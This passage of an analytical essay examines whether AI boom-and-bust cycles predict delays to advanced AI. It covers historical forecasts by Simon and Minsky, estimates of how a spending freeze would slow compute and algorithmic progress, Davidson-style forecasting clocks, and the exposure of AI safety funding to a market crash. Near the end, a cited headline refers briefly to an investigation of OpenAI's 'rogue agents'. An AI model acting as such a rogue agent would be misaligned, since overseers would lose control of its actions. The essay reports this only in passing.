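Even correct dates would be weak evidence, because a fairly regular pattern is easy to find by chance. The first and last dates are 60 years apart, so an event placed at random between them has a one in six chance of landing within five years of the middle. With five such events to choose from, the chance that at least one does so is 60 per cent. Chauvet had plenty of other criticism to choose from, including books by the librarian Mortimer Taube (1961) and Dreyfus (1972), and Lighthill's report (1973).

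The cycle also measures debate among philosophers and psychologists, not funding or performance. Chauvet doesn't count critical papers by year, so it is unclear whether criticism peaked at these dates. The conventional first winter began 16 years after the first date, and the second winter began slightly before the second date. OpenAI released GPT-3 two years after the third date.

### Did every boom promise human-level AI?

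Arguments from past cycles usually assume that researchers in each boom promised a machine as intelligent as a person and failed to deliver it. Muehlhauser checked this by finding many of the original predictions and reading them in context. Several leading researchers of the 1950s and 1960s were far too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, but by 1970 he expected them in 1994, give or take ten years.

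Some of the most famous quotations are less reliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot Shakey, said the reporter had invented many quotations and described demonstrations that never took place. The article also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later claimed he had expected it to take between four and 400 years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him taking that view before 1981. The forecast Minsky published in 1967 is authentic and bold enough to show overconfidence.

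The other famous example is Simon's statement in 1960 that machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage says that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers. This defence is only partly convincing, because people can have a comparative advantage even if machines are better at everything. They would do the jobs in which machines outperform them least. The passage therefore qualifies Simon's forecast about employment more than his claim about what machines could do.

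Many of their contemporaries were unconvinced. At a panel in 1961, Minsky and John McCarthy tried to persuade John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee, that computers would soon do much more. Pierce replied, "How long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Claude Shannon, on the same panel, thought that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different type of computer. Muehlhauser finds Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the methods of the time largely correct. These sceptics had no earlier AI winter to point to and based their conclusions on what the programs could do. Muehlhauser thinks a careful analyst with a week or more to study the field would probably have agreed with them.

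The boom of the early 1980s, by contrast, seems to have produced few predictions of human-level AI. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser used contains only three by individuals from the years 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three extrapolated from growth in computing power and had little to do with expert systems. Muehlhauser came across several predictions that the collection had missed, so the small number is only suggestive, but articles from the time support his view. A 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing true machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but most of it was about how hard it was to make even narrow programs work. Japan's Fifth Generation project is the clearest exception.

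Only one of the two earlier booms was mainly about human-level AI. The present boom resembles it in this respect, since several prominent people have again predicted human-level AI within a few years. The mistakes of Simon, Minsky and Good are a fair warning about such forecasts, but they come from a small group in a single period.

By the early 1970s, most researchers had given up hope of reaching human-level AI within a few years. The worst bust, the collapse of the expert systems companies, came more than a decade later. No earlier boom is a clear case of investors paying for human-level AI, failing to get it and abandoning the whole field.

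## What a fall in funding would do to progress

We can estimate how much a cut in AI spending would slow the technology, though we can't predict from past cycles whether investors will make one. At current growth rates, a three-year freeze in spending would leave the leading models about one to two and a half years behind where they would otherwise have been. Halving the spending as well would add only a few months to the delay. The range is wide mainly because researchers disagree about how much better methods depend on bigger computers.

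### What the money buys

Developers improve AI models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of the same amount. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies may cut their investments sharply if those investments fail to produce revenue, which would greatly slow the growth of training compute and make further gains depend more on better methods.

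The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year and the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 1.49-fold, which together imply compute growth of about 5.2-fold. Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the doublings in compute, and cheaper hardware for about a quarter.

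In the 1990s, most of the growth in training compute came from general-purpose computers, which kept improving because they had many buyers outside AI. If every AI laboratory had frozen its computer budget in 1990, training runs could have kept growing at nearly the same pace. A freeze now would cut growth in training compute from fivefold a year to about 1.5-fold.

Even that 1.5-fold growth might not continue through a bust. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia makes these chips mainly for AI data centres, and if its customers stopped increasing their spending, it would have less reason to develop the next generation. But Nvidia's profit margins are high, so it could cut prices in a slump. That might make up for a year or two of slower improvement,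 but not for much longer.

Developers also can't compensate indefinitely by running their existing chips for longer. Training runs have grown longer by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because newer chips and methods overtake them. Developers will probably reach that limit around 2027.

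### The equation for new ideas

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. A common version is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency. If new methods let a developer reach the same performance with a third of the compute, *A* has tripled. The compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.
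- *R* is research effort, which combines the work of researchers with the compute they use for experiments.
- *a* is the return on extra effort. If it is 1, twice the effort produces ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, perhaps because several teams make the same discovery.
- *b* is how quickly ideas become harder to find. If it is 0, they never do. The higher it is, the more effort the next improvement takes.
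- *c* is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, can grow at a steady rate only if *R*ᵃ rises as fast as *A*ᵇ, where *R* is research effort. The growth rate of *A* therefore settles at *a*/*b* times that of *R*. Cunningham and colleagues assume that *A* and *R* have both tripled each year, which makes *a*/*b* about 1.

Steady progress in this model requires ever more research effort. If effort stops growing, progress slows gradually rather than stopping. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1. With constant effort, researchers add the same absolute amount to *A* every year, which is a shrinking proportion of the existing total. Efficiency grows 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. Over the three years it grows 4.3-fold, compared with 27-fold if effort had kept tripling.

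### How far better methods need more compute

The equation treats algorithmic efficiency as a single number for small and large models alike. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give evidence that this is wrong in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to explain an earlier estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

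The researchers trained small language models, with up to 29 million parameters, and removed modern improvements one at a time to measure how much more compute the models needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes they tested made a modern model only 7.9 times as efficient as one from before 2017, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

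They then compared models of different sizes and found that two changes became more valuable as compute increased. The larger of the two was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. LSTMs read text one piece at a time while carrying forward a summary, whereas Transformers compare all the pieces of a passage directly. A Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did to reach a low standard of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one.

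The other change corrected advice from Jared Kaplan's group on how to divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. The group had recommended putting most of any increase into the model. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind used a model called Chinchilla to show that the model and the text should grow together. Following the old advice wasted little compute on small models but more on large ones.

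| Change | Estimated gain at the compute typical of notable 2023 models |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

Measured in doublings, the first two changes make up 88 per cent of the total. If developers had discovered nothing after the Transformer but kept building bigger models, their measured advantage over LSTMs would still have grown every year. That growth would have counted as steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved an algorithm. When compute stops growing, this kind of progress stops too, however many researchers are working. Gundlach and colleagues add that a shortage of compute would make ideas whose advantage grows with scale harder to discover, since they look unremarkable in small tests.

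The weakest part of this argument is the extrapolation. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the study used LSTM experiments of fewer than 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations each to estimate gains for training runs of up to 10²³, a million times as many. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the crucial difference between the two designs by 25 per cent, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain. But that check can't show whether the same pattern holds at untested sizes. LSTMs might also have done better at large scale if researchers had spent years tuning them.

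The study also stops in 2023, before developers made much use of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind recent reasoning models. Ho notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 although training compute grew little. This is evidence against a strict link between training compute and progress, but it doesn't show what a general spending freeze would do, because companies were still spending more on data and experiments.

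### Better data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have moved from lightly filtered web pages to text they select, or generate with other models, to teach particular skills.

Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested part of this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model design and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using many combinations of design and text. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and better designs 3.7-fold. They caution that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can learn from poorer text. They also caution that many new designs were valuable because they made large training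 runs possible.

Estimates of the overall pace of progress differ widely, partly because they cover different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a blog post whose author says they have no experience training language models, gives the lowest figure for learning algorithms alone.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Learning algorithms since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself | About 1.3-fold |
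| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Designs and public text, in small models | 1.57-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods from 2012 to 2023, extrapolated to large models | 2.1-fold |
| Ho, of Epoch AI | All training, including better data and reinforcement learning | 10-fold (80% range: 2 to 50) |

Better data might keep models improving when chips are scarce, but it also costs money. Ho cites revenue of more than $1 billion at Surge AI, which sells training data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Some of the biggest savings come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. One early distilled model kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with 3 per cent of the compute. But someone has to train the larger model first, so distillation is much better at making existing abilities cheaper than at producing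 new ones.

Old abilities become much cheaper to reproduce. In the blog post's example, training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later a hobbyist could match it for $73. The author guesses that this 600-fold saving came from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better learning algorithms (5-fold), more efficient code (2.5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Using models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. In a bust, many companies could therefore keep finding new uses for AI while the best models improved slowly.

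### A three-year freeze

If developers froze their spending on training for three years, cheaper hardware alone would raise training compute 3.3-fold. At the usual fivefold growth a year, it would have risen 125-fold. Developers would therefore have about a thirty-eighth of the compute they would otherwise have had. If spending then grew at its old rate again, they would need another 2.3 years to reach that level.

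If developers instead halve their spending at the start and keep it there for three years, compute grows only 1.65-fold and the delay rises to 2.7 years. Most of that delay comes from the three years without spending growth. The halving itself adds only five months, because compute has been doubling every five months.

Better methods could shorten these delays. A model's abilities depend roughly on its effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If methods improve threefold a year regardless of spending, effective compute normally grows 15-fold a year, and a 38-fold shortage represents only 1.3 years of progress. The table gives results for other assumptions.

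| What happens to algorithmic progress | Delay if spending is frozen | Delay if spending is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at tenfold a year | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
| Continues at threefold a year | 1.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Follows the ideas equation, with research effort frozen or halved too | 2.0 years, rising to 2.6 | 2.5 years, rising to 3.1 |
| Slows in proportion to compute | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |

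In the third row, the delay keeps growing after spending recovers, because the freeze leaves later researchers with less earlier work to build on. The first two rows are probably too optimistic about a real bust, since companies short of money would also cut research and data.

The effect also depends on which spending stops growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the world's stock of AI chips can keep growing for years if companies buy the same amount every year, because the old chips still work. The amount of new computing capacity sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If spending on chips froze and nobody retired any, the stock would nearly double in the first year and reach about five times its original size after three. On the old trend, it would have grown nearly 16-fold in those three years, but it would have reached five times its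 original size only 1.2 years sooner.

A developer that still had money might gain from a bust. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because supply was tight. If weaker companies failed, Google or Meta could take over their computing capacity cheaply. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so they would benefit from lower prices only if they could still pay.

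All these delays are measured against compute growing fivefold a year, a pace that may not last even without a bust. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that once the leading developers have taken over most of the available chips, total spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to grow fourfold a year. Bigger data centres also take longer to build. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, if each tenfold increase in compute adds a year to the lead time, a trillion-dollar cluster that would have been ready around 2030 arrives around 2035. If growth was going to slow to 2.5-fold a year anyway, a three-year freeze would leave developers with about a fifth of the compute they would have had, rather than the thirty-eighth implied by fivefold growth.

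### Forecasts of a longer slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives the closest published estimate. It measures progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person needs for a software task that AI can complete half of the time. The time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while the compute developers used for research and training also grew exponentially.

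Whitfill and colleagues use the ideas equation but assume that the compute available for experiments is the only limit on research. Growth in compute then raises the time horizon directly, through bigger training runs, and indirectly, through better methods. Both effects are proportional to the growth of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast (on a logarithmic scale).

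They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts from 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would by 2029 manage tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, it would take until 2033. If AI has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

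Under the same assumptions, a permanent freeze in spending would make every further step take about four times as long, so a milestone two years away would be eight years away. These delays are longer than those in the table because this slowdown is permanent.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the rise slowed a little at the highest levels of compute, which could be a sign of diminishing returns. When they allowed for this, the delay in reaching one-week tasks grew from two years to seven. The forecast is evidently very sensitive to this slight slowdown, which they measured in only two families of models.

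Assuming that compute is the only limit on research changes the result only slightly. In a variant that also includes human researchers, whose numbers keep growing, halving the growth of compute slows growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. But neither version allows for AI systems taking over the research and speeding it up.

### Davidson's clocks

Some forecasters estimate the chance of AGI only from how long people have been trying to build it, without modelling the causes of progress. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) treats each year since 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI, with the same unknown chance of success each time. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, each of which slightly lowers the estimated chance. Under a simple updating rule, a forecaster who began with a chance of 1 in 300 a year would put it at 1 in 365 after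 those failures.

Davidson considers measuring trials in researcher-years or in the compute used to develop AI, as well as in calendar years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, and other plausible choices gave estimates from 1 to 18 per cent. The method deliberately ignores most evidence about what AI can do, so the 8 per cent is of little use as a forecast now, but the choice between these measures is still useful for thinking about a bust.

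Suppose that the number of AI researchers has long been growing by 10 per cent a year. The total work done so far then equals 11 years of work at the current level, and it would normally grow by 33 per cent in the next three years. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the total would still grow by 27 per cent, because the existing researchers would keep working. A spending freeze would slow the growth of training compute much more, from the normal seven doublings in three years to fewer than two.

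The next table uses an invented figure of 10 per cent for the normal chance of AGI over three years on each of the three clocks. On the researcher and compute clocks, each doubling carries the same chance of AGI.

| Clock | Normal growth | Staff and spending frozen | Staff and spending halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Researcher-years | 10% | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Training compute | 10% | 2.6% | 1.1% |

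A slump slows a clock most when the input it measures had been growing fast. If the number of researchers had been growing 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate at some leading companies, a freeze would slow the researcher clock nearly as much as the compute clock. The second AI winter would hardly have affected a compute clock, because computers kept improving anyway. A forecaster who concludes from that winter that a slump does little harm is relying on the compute clock, which a slump would now nearly stop.

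None of the three clocks is obviously right. The passing of time can stand in for things that money speeds up only slightly, such as training new scientists, though it doesn't produce inventions by itself. Compute has been closely tied to recent progress, but nobody knows whether more of it is enough for AGI. A forecaster who gave the three clocks equal weight would lower the chance from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent if funding froze, and to about 5 per cent if it halved.

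### Can AI systems replace the lost researchers?

AI systems now do some AI research, so they add to *R* in the ideas equation. If a company cut half of its researchers while AI doubled the output of the rest, its research output would stay the same. In a 2026 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers said AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and researchers at Anthropic reported being about four times as productive. These gains are already part of the current pace of progress, so only further gains during a slump could make up for researchers who left.

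Cunningham and colleagues calculate that such gains would speed up progress, without any growth in staff or compute, if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Models gain about 6.5 points on this index when effective compute grows 2.7-fold. The best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. If researchers became four times as productive over that period, their productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold.

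So AI probably could not yet have sustained the pace alone. The true figure may be below 9 per cent, since Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. But they think the effect is getting stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A bust in 2028 could therefore do less damage to research than one in 2026.

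AI systems that do research need chips to run on, and more chips to test their ideas. In 2024 about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and training compute went on final training runs, and most of the rest went on experiments. If a company with the same split lost half of its compute but kept its final runs at full size, it would have to cut everything else by 56 per cent. Nobody has measured well how much having more ideas can make up for running fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite only one direct attempt, which they describe as inconclusive.

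They also give an extreme example of what could happen if new methods work only at large scale. In it, a model's ability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of its algorithmic efficiency and its training compute. With compute at 10 and efficiency at 5, ability is 50. Raising efficiency to 10 raises ability to 100, but raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves ability at 100 until the developer gets more compute. In that case, even brilliant AI researchers could not raise ability above this limit while the budget was frozen.

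In a slump, training data may be what AI could improve most cheaply in research. Patel and his co-author report AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could find better training text by trying many versions on small models. Ho thinks that better practice environments for reinforcement learning might bring large gains without bigger training runs. No one has properly tested either idea at the scale of the leading models, where gains from filtering text may be smaller.

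## How safety researchers should use hype-cycle arguments

The hype-cycle argument is a good reason for AI safety researchers to prepare for a crash, but only a weak reason to expect advanced AI much later. With plausible figures, a 30 per cent chance of a crash delays a forecaster's median date for advanced AI by a few months. A crash could do more harm to safety work, because much of its funding comes from fortunes made in technology companies.

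### Five premises

The argument has five premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Earlier AI booms ended in busts. This needs records of funding, companies and jobs.
2. The technology improved more slowly during those busts. This needs measurements of performance from the same years.
3. The present boom has the weaknesses that ended the earlier ones. This needs a comparison of causes, such as costs and customers, and not just of moods.
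4. Investors will therefore probably cut their spending sharply. This needs the accounts of today's companies.
5. The cut would delay advanced AI by years. This needs an estimate of how far progress depends on money.

The historical evidence for a bust is strongest for the expert systems companies. There is little evidence that the technology slowed, since chess programs and speech recognition kept improving through the second winter. The case that a spending cut would delay AI is stronger now than in 1990, because training the best models has become so expensive. Anyone who expects a crash to delay AI should therefore argue mainly from present spending rather than from what happened after 1974 or 1987.

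Some people use a shorter version. They treat a crash as evidence that the optimists misjudged the technology, whether or not it slows research.

### Why insiders may be too optimistic

We have good reason to distrust forecasts from inside the field, regardless of hype cycles, because people who expect AI to matter soon are more likely to work on it. Suppose computer scientists' guesses about the arrival of human-level AI are spread evenly from 2030 to 2130, and only those who expect it by 2050 join the field. The average guess in the field will be 2040, while the average in the whole profession is 2080, even if everyone answers honestly. Fundraising adds to the bias, since a company can raise more by promising a revolution in three years than in thirty. Safety organisations have a similar incentive, because donors give more readily to urgent causes.

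But this bias is a reason to give less weight to insiders' opinions, not to believe the opposite. It matters less for direct measurements, because a researcher's optimism doesn't change whether a model solves a problem. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review of past technology forecasts which suggests that extrapolating measured trends usually works better than asking experts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 forecasting questions whose answers were known, and found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers.

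Measurements can still mislead if researchers choose tests that suit their models. Prieto notes that the results are consistent with benchmark scores rising faster than AI's effect on the world. The best reply to the hype-cycle argument therefore relies on tasks people would pay for and on measured changes in how fast people work.

### The argument in use

*How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* (2025) uses the shorter version. It is a post on a forum for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find where money and careers do the most good. The post argues that a bubble is highly probable and that its bursting would be "a strong signal that this optimism has been misplaced". It warns that believers might excuse their old forecasts by reinterpreting them until they seem correct, or by repeatedly postponing the date, as Elon Musk has done with self-driving Teslas.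 During 2025, for example, the Metaculus forecast for AGI slipped from 2030 to 2033.

Forecasters who postpone their predicted date every year should lose credibility, but some have moved their dates earlier as well as later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030 (AI Futures Project, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, 2026). A few months later, he moved his median for an earlier milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

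A comment defending the post argues that investors expect only ordinary things of AI, such as help with spreadsheets and customer service. On this argument, if AI fails even at those, AGI must be far away, just as a computer that couldn't play chess would be a long way from general intelligence. The reasoning is sound if customers stop buying because the products don't work, but not if shares fall because interest rates rise or competition cuts prices.

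Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be near or far, and gives a crash a 40 per cent chance if AGI is near and a 60 per cent chance if it is far. After a crash, the chance that AGI is near falls from 50 to 40 per cent. A much bigger change would be justified only if crashes were rare when the technology is doing well, and they aren't. Todd (2024), in *AI stocks could crash*, points out that Nvidia's shares fell by about 60 per cent in 2022 alone.

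The EA post cites a survey in which 76 per cent of AI experts thought current approaches were unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. One commenter replied that many of them might still put the chance at 10 per cent or more, which would justify the few hundred people and few hundred million dollars a year then going to safety work. Another objected that the money could go towards preventing nuclear war instead, and that some proposed AI policies might increase the danger. Even if a 10 per cent chance is enough to justify some safety work, researchers still have to decide how much and which kind.

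Discounting the optimists can also do harm. In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argued that Open Philanthropy had made grants guided by timelines that were much too long, citing a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra with a median of 2050. Some people who knew the organisation replied that much of its AI safety funding had been aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines. Others pointed out that many outside forecasters had expected even slower progress, and that some safety researchers had set dates that were probably too early. Outsiders would find it hard to settle who controlled the grants, but the dispute shows that a funder can lose valuable years by assuming that excitement about AI is hype.

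The journalist Dylan Matthews made that mistake in public. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls writing, after attending an EA conference in 2015, that worries about AI were distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. He had assumed that banks, insurers and mainstream computer scientists would be preparing if AI were likely to change the world, and he distrusted any argument that required much imagination. He has dropped that assumption and tries to resist that distrust. He now gives the people who worried early much more credit, though he still doubts their wilder forecasts, such as economic growth of 30 per cent a year.

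His account is a useful warning to sceptics, but it is only one case, and he now works for Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. He also mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose predictions were often wrong. A group's good record on AI is a reason to consider its next forecast, but that forecast still needs its own evidence.

### A planning example

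A forecaster can calculate how much a possible crash should change a plan. One example is a plan that depends on when an "automated coder" arrives, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of the three forecasters in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) gives it a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035, if developers go as fast as they technically can. For the other dates, we can assume that the chance rises evenly from zero in January 2027 to 60 per cent in January 2030, then evenly to 80 per cent in January 2035, and by two percentage points a year after that. The median arrival date is then July 2029.

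Suppose a crash in January 2028 cuts progress to a third of its normal speed for three years. After those three years the technology is two years behind, which is within the range estimated for a three-year spending freeze. In this scenario, the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 falls from 60 to 33 per cent. If the crash has a 30 per cent chance, the overall chance of an automated coder by that date is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 33, or 52 per cent.

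Nobody knows the chance of a crash, so it makes sense to try several values. In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, the writer Remmelt put the chance of a large, lasting fall in AI investment within five years at 80 per cent in October 2024, raised it to 90, returned to 80 in November, and had lowered it to 40 by February 2025.

| Chance and type of crash | Median date | Date by which the chance reaches 80% |
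|---|---|---|
| No crash | July 2029 | January 2035 |
| 30%, three slow years | November 2029 | December 2035 |
| 50%, three slow years | August 2030 | May 2036 |
| 100%, three slow years | July 2031 | January 2037 |
| 30%, spending never grows again | December 2029 | September 2038 |

The last row assumes that every further step takes four times as long, as it would in a permanent freeze under the assumptions of Whitfill and colleagues. The median moves by only five months, because there is still a 70 per cent chance of no crash, but the later date moves by more than three and a half years. Kokotajlo expects a similar effect even without a crash. In a debate quoted in *What happens if we have another AI winter*, he said that companies could not keep multiplying their training budgets beyond about 2030, and that if AI had not transformed the economy by then, reaching AGI might take quite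 a long time.

Adding this delay to the published forecasts could count the same risk twice, because those forecasts may already allow for slower growth in data centres. A forecaster whose dates include that possibility should not add the whole delay. But the example treats the crash only as a loss of money. If disappointing models caused it, the delay should be longer.

Most plans should change little in advance of a possible crash. Suppose a quick method for monitoring today's coding agents helps only if automated coders arrive before 2030, and a doctoral programme helps only if automated coders arrive after its students finish in January 2033. Without a crash, the monitoring project has a 60 per cent chance of being useful and the doctoral programme has a 28 per cent chance. With a 30 per cent risk of a crash, the chances are 52 and 30 per cent, so the doctoral programme gains about a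 quarter in value relative to the monitoring project. That could decide a close choice, but it would not change the choice if the monitoring project was already twice as valuable. Someone certain of a crash would put the chances at 33 and 36 per cent, and should reconsider both projects.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, takes a similar position. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity work says that one team plans for AI that transforms the world within a few years, the others hedge across different dates, and most of the work is worth doing even if timelines are long. Hiring plans, leases and cash reserves are more sensitive to a crash, because an organisation has to pay its staff whether or not its research will be useful later.

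### Who pays for safety work

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives these estimates for 13 funders as of 1 November. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
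| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | A large stake in OpenAI |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 | More than a dozen donors, none employed by major AI companies |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 |
| Eight others | 62 | 238 | Various |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving's share of the total falls from 72 to 54 per cent, but the field still depends heavily on one couple's fortune. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which donors other than the couple supplied just over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain because the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

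Todd noted in 2024 that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation still seemed to own shares in Meta, and that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. He expects that if AI shares fell, other shares and cryptocurrencies would probably fall too, and donors' wealth might halve. If the OpenAI Foundation then gave nothing and every other funder halved its 2026 spending, the total would be about $800 million. That is still more than in 2025, but organisations that had hired based on their 2026 grants would have to lay people off.

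The next wave of money is even more exposed to a fall in AI valuations. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions* valued the pledges at $37.8 billion when the company was worth $380 billion, so they equal about a tenth of the company and would rise and fall with its value. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports a projection that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American giving of all kinds. The article also points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI companies just when the case for checking them grew stronger.

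Some donors hold AI shares as part of a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors have more to spend when safety work is most urgent. They lose money if AI stalls, but then there is more time for the work. The strategy works badly if shares crash while the technology keeps advancing. Commenters on Todd's post also objected that it gives donors a financial interest in the companies they want to restrain.

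Researchers can protect themselves better than donors can. Multi-year grants help, such as the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving recommended for Epoch AI. Money from legitimately earned shares is also safer than grants were from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The charities it had funded had to worry about returning the money. But an organisation that took on long leases and permanent staff during the boom, as Symbolics did in the 1980s, would still be in trouble.

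Safety teams inside AI companies face a different risk. A comment on *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* points out that companies can cut spending on training and research at short notice, whereas data centres take years to pay for themselves. Safety research is part of the spending that companies can cut quickly, and managers short of money may prefer work that brings in customers. But researchers who lose their jobs could join independent groups, and a glut of chips would make their experiments cheaper.

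### Political attention and useful time

Political support could fall faster than funding. Leicht argues in *Bubble Politics* that AI policy experts earned their reputations by correctly predicting that AI would advance faster than others expected. A crash would seem to prove them wrong even if the models kept improving. Politicians were already asking him whether GPT-5 was a flop. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* predicts that people would dismiss warnings about AGI as a sales pitch after a crash.

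A slump might also make it easier to pass laws on copyright, product liability or working conditions, because AI companies would have less money for lobbying and fewer allies in government. Laws aimed at AGI would probably be harder to pass, because fewer people would believe in it. Leicht advises people who made aggressive forecasts to keep quiet until interest returns. That might protect their reputations, but it would waste much of the time a slump gives them. It would be better to argue for safety rules now, using harms and failures that people can already observe, so that the argument does not depend on a predicted date.

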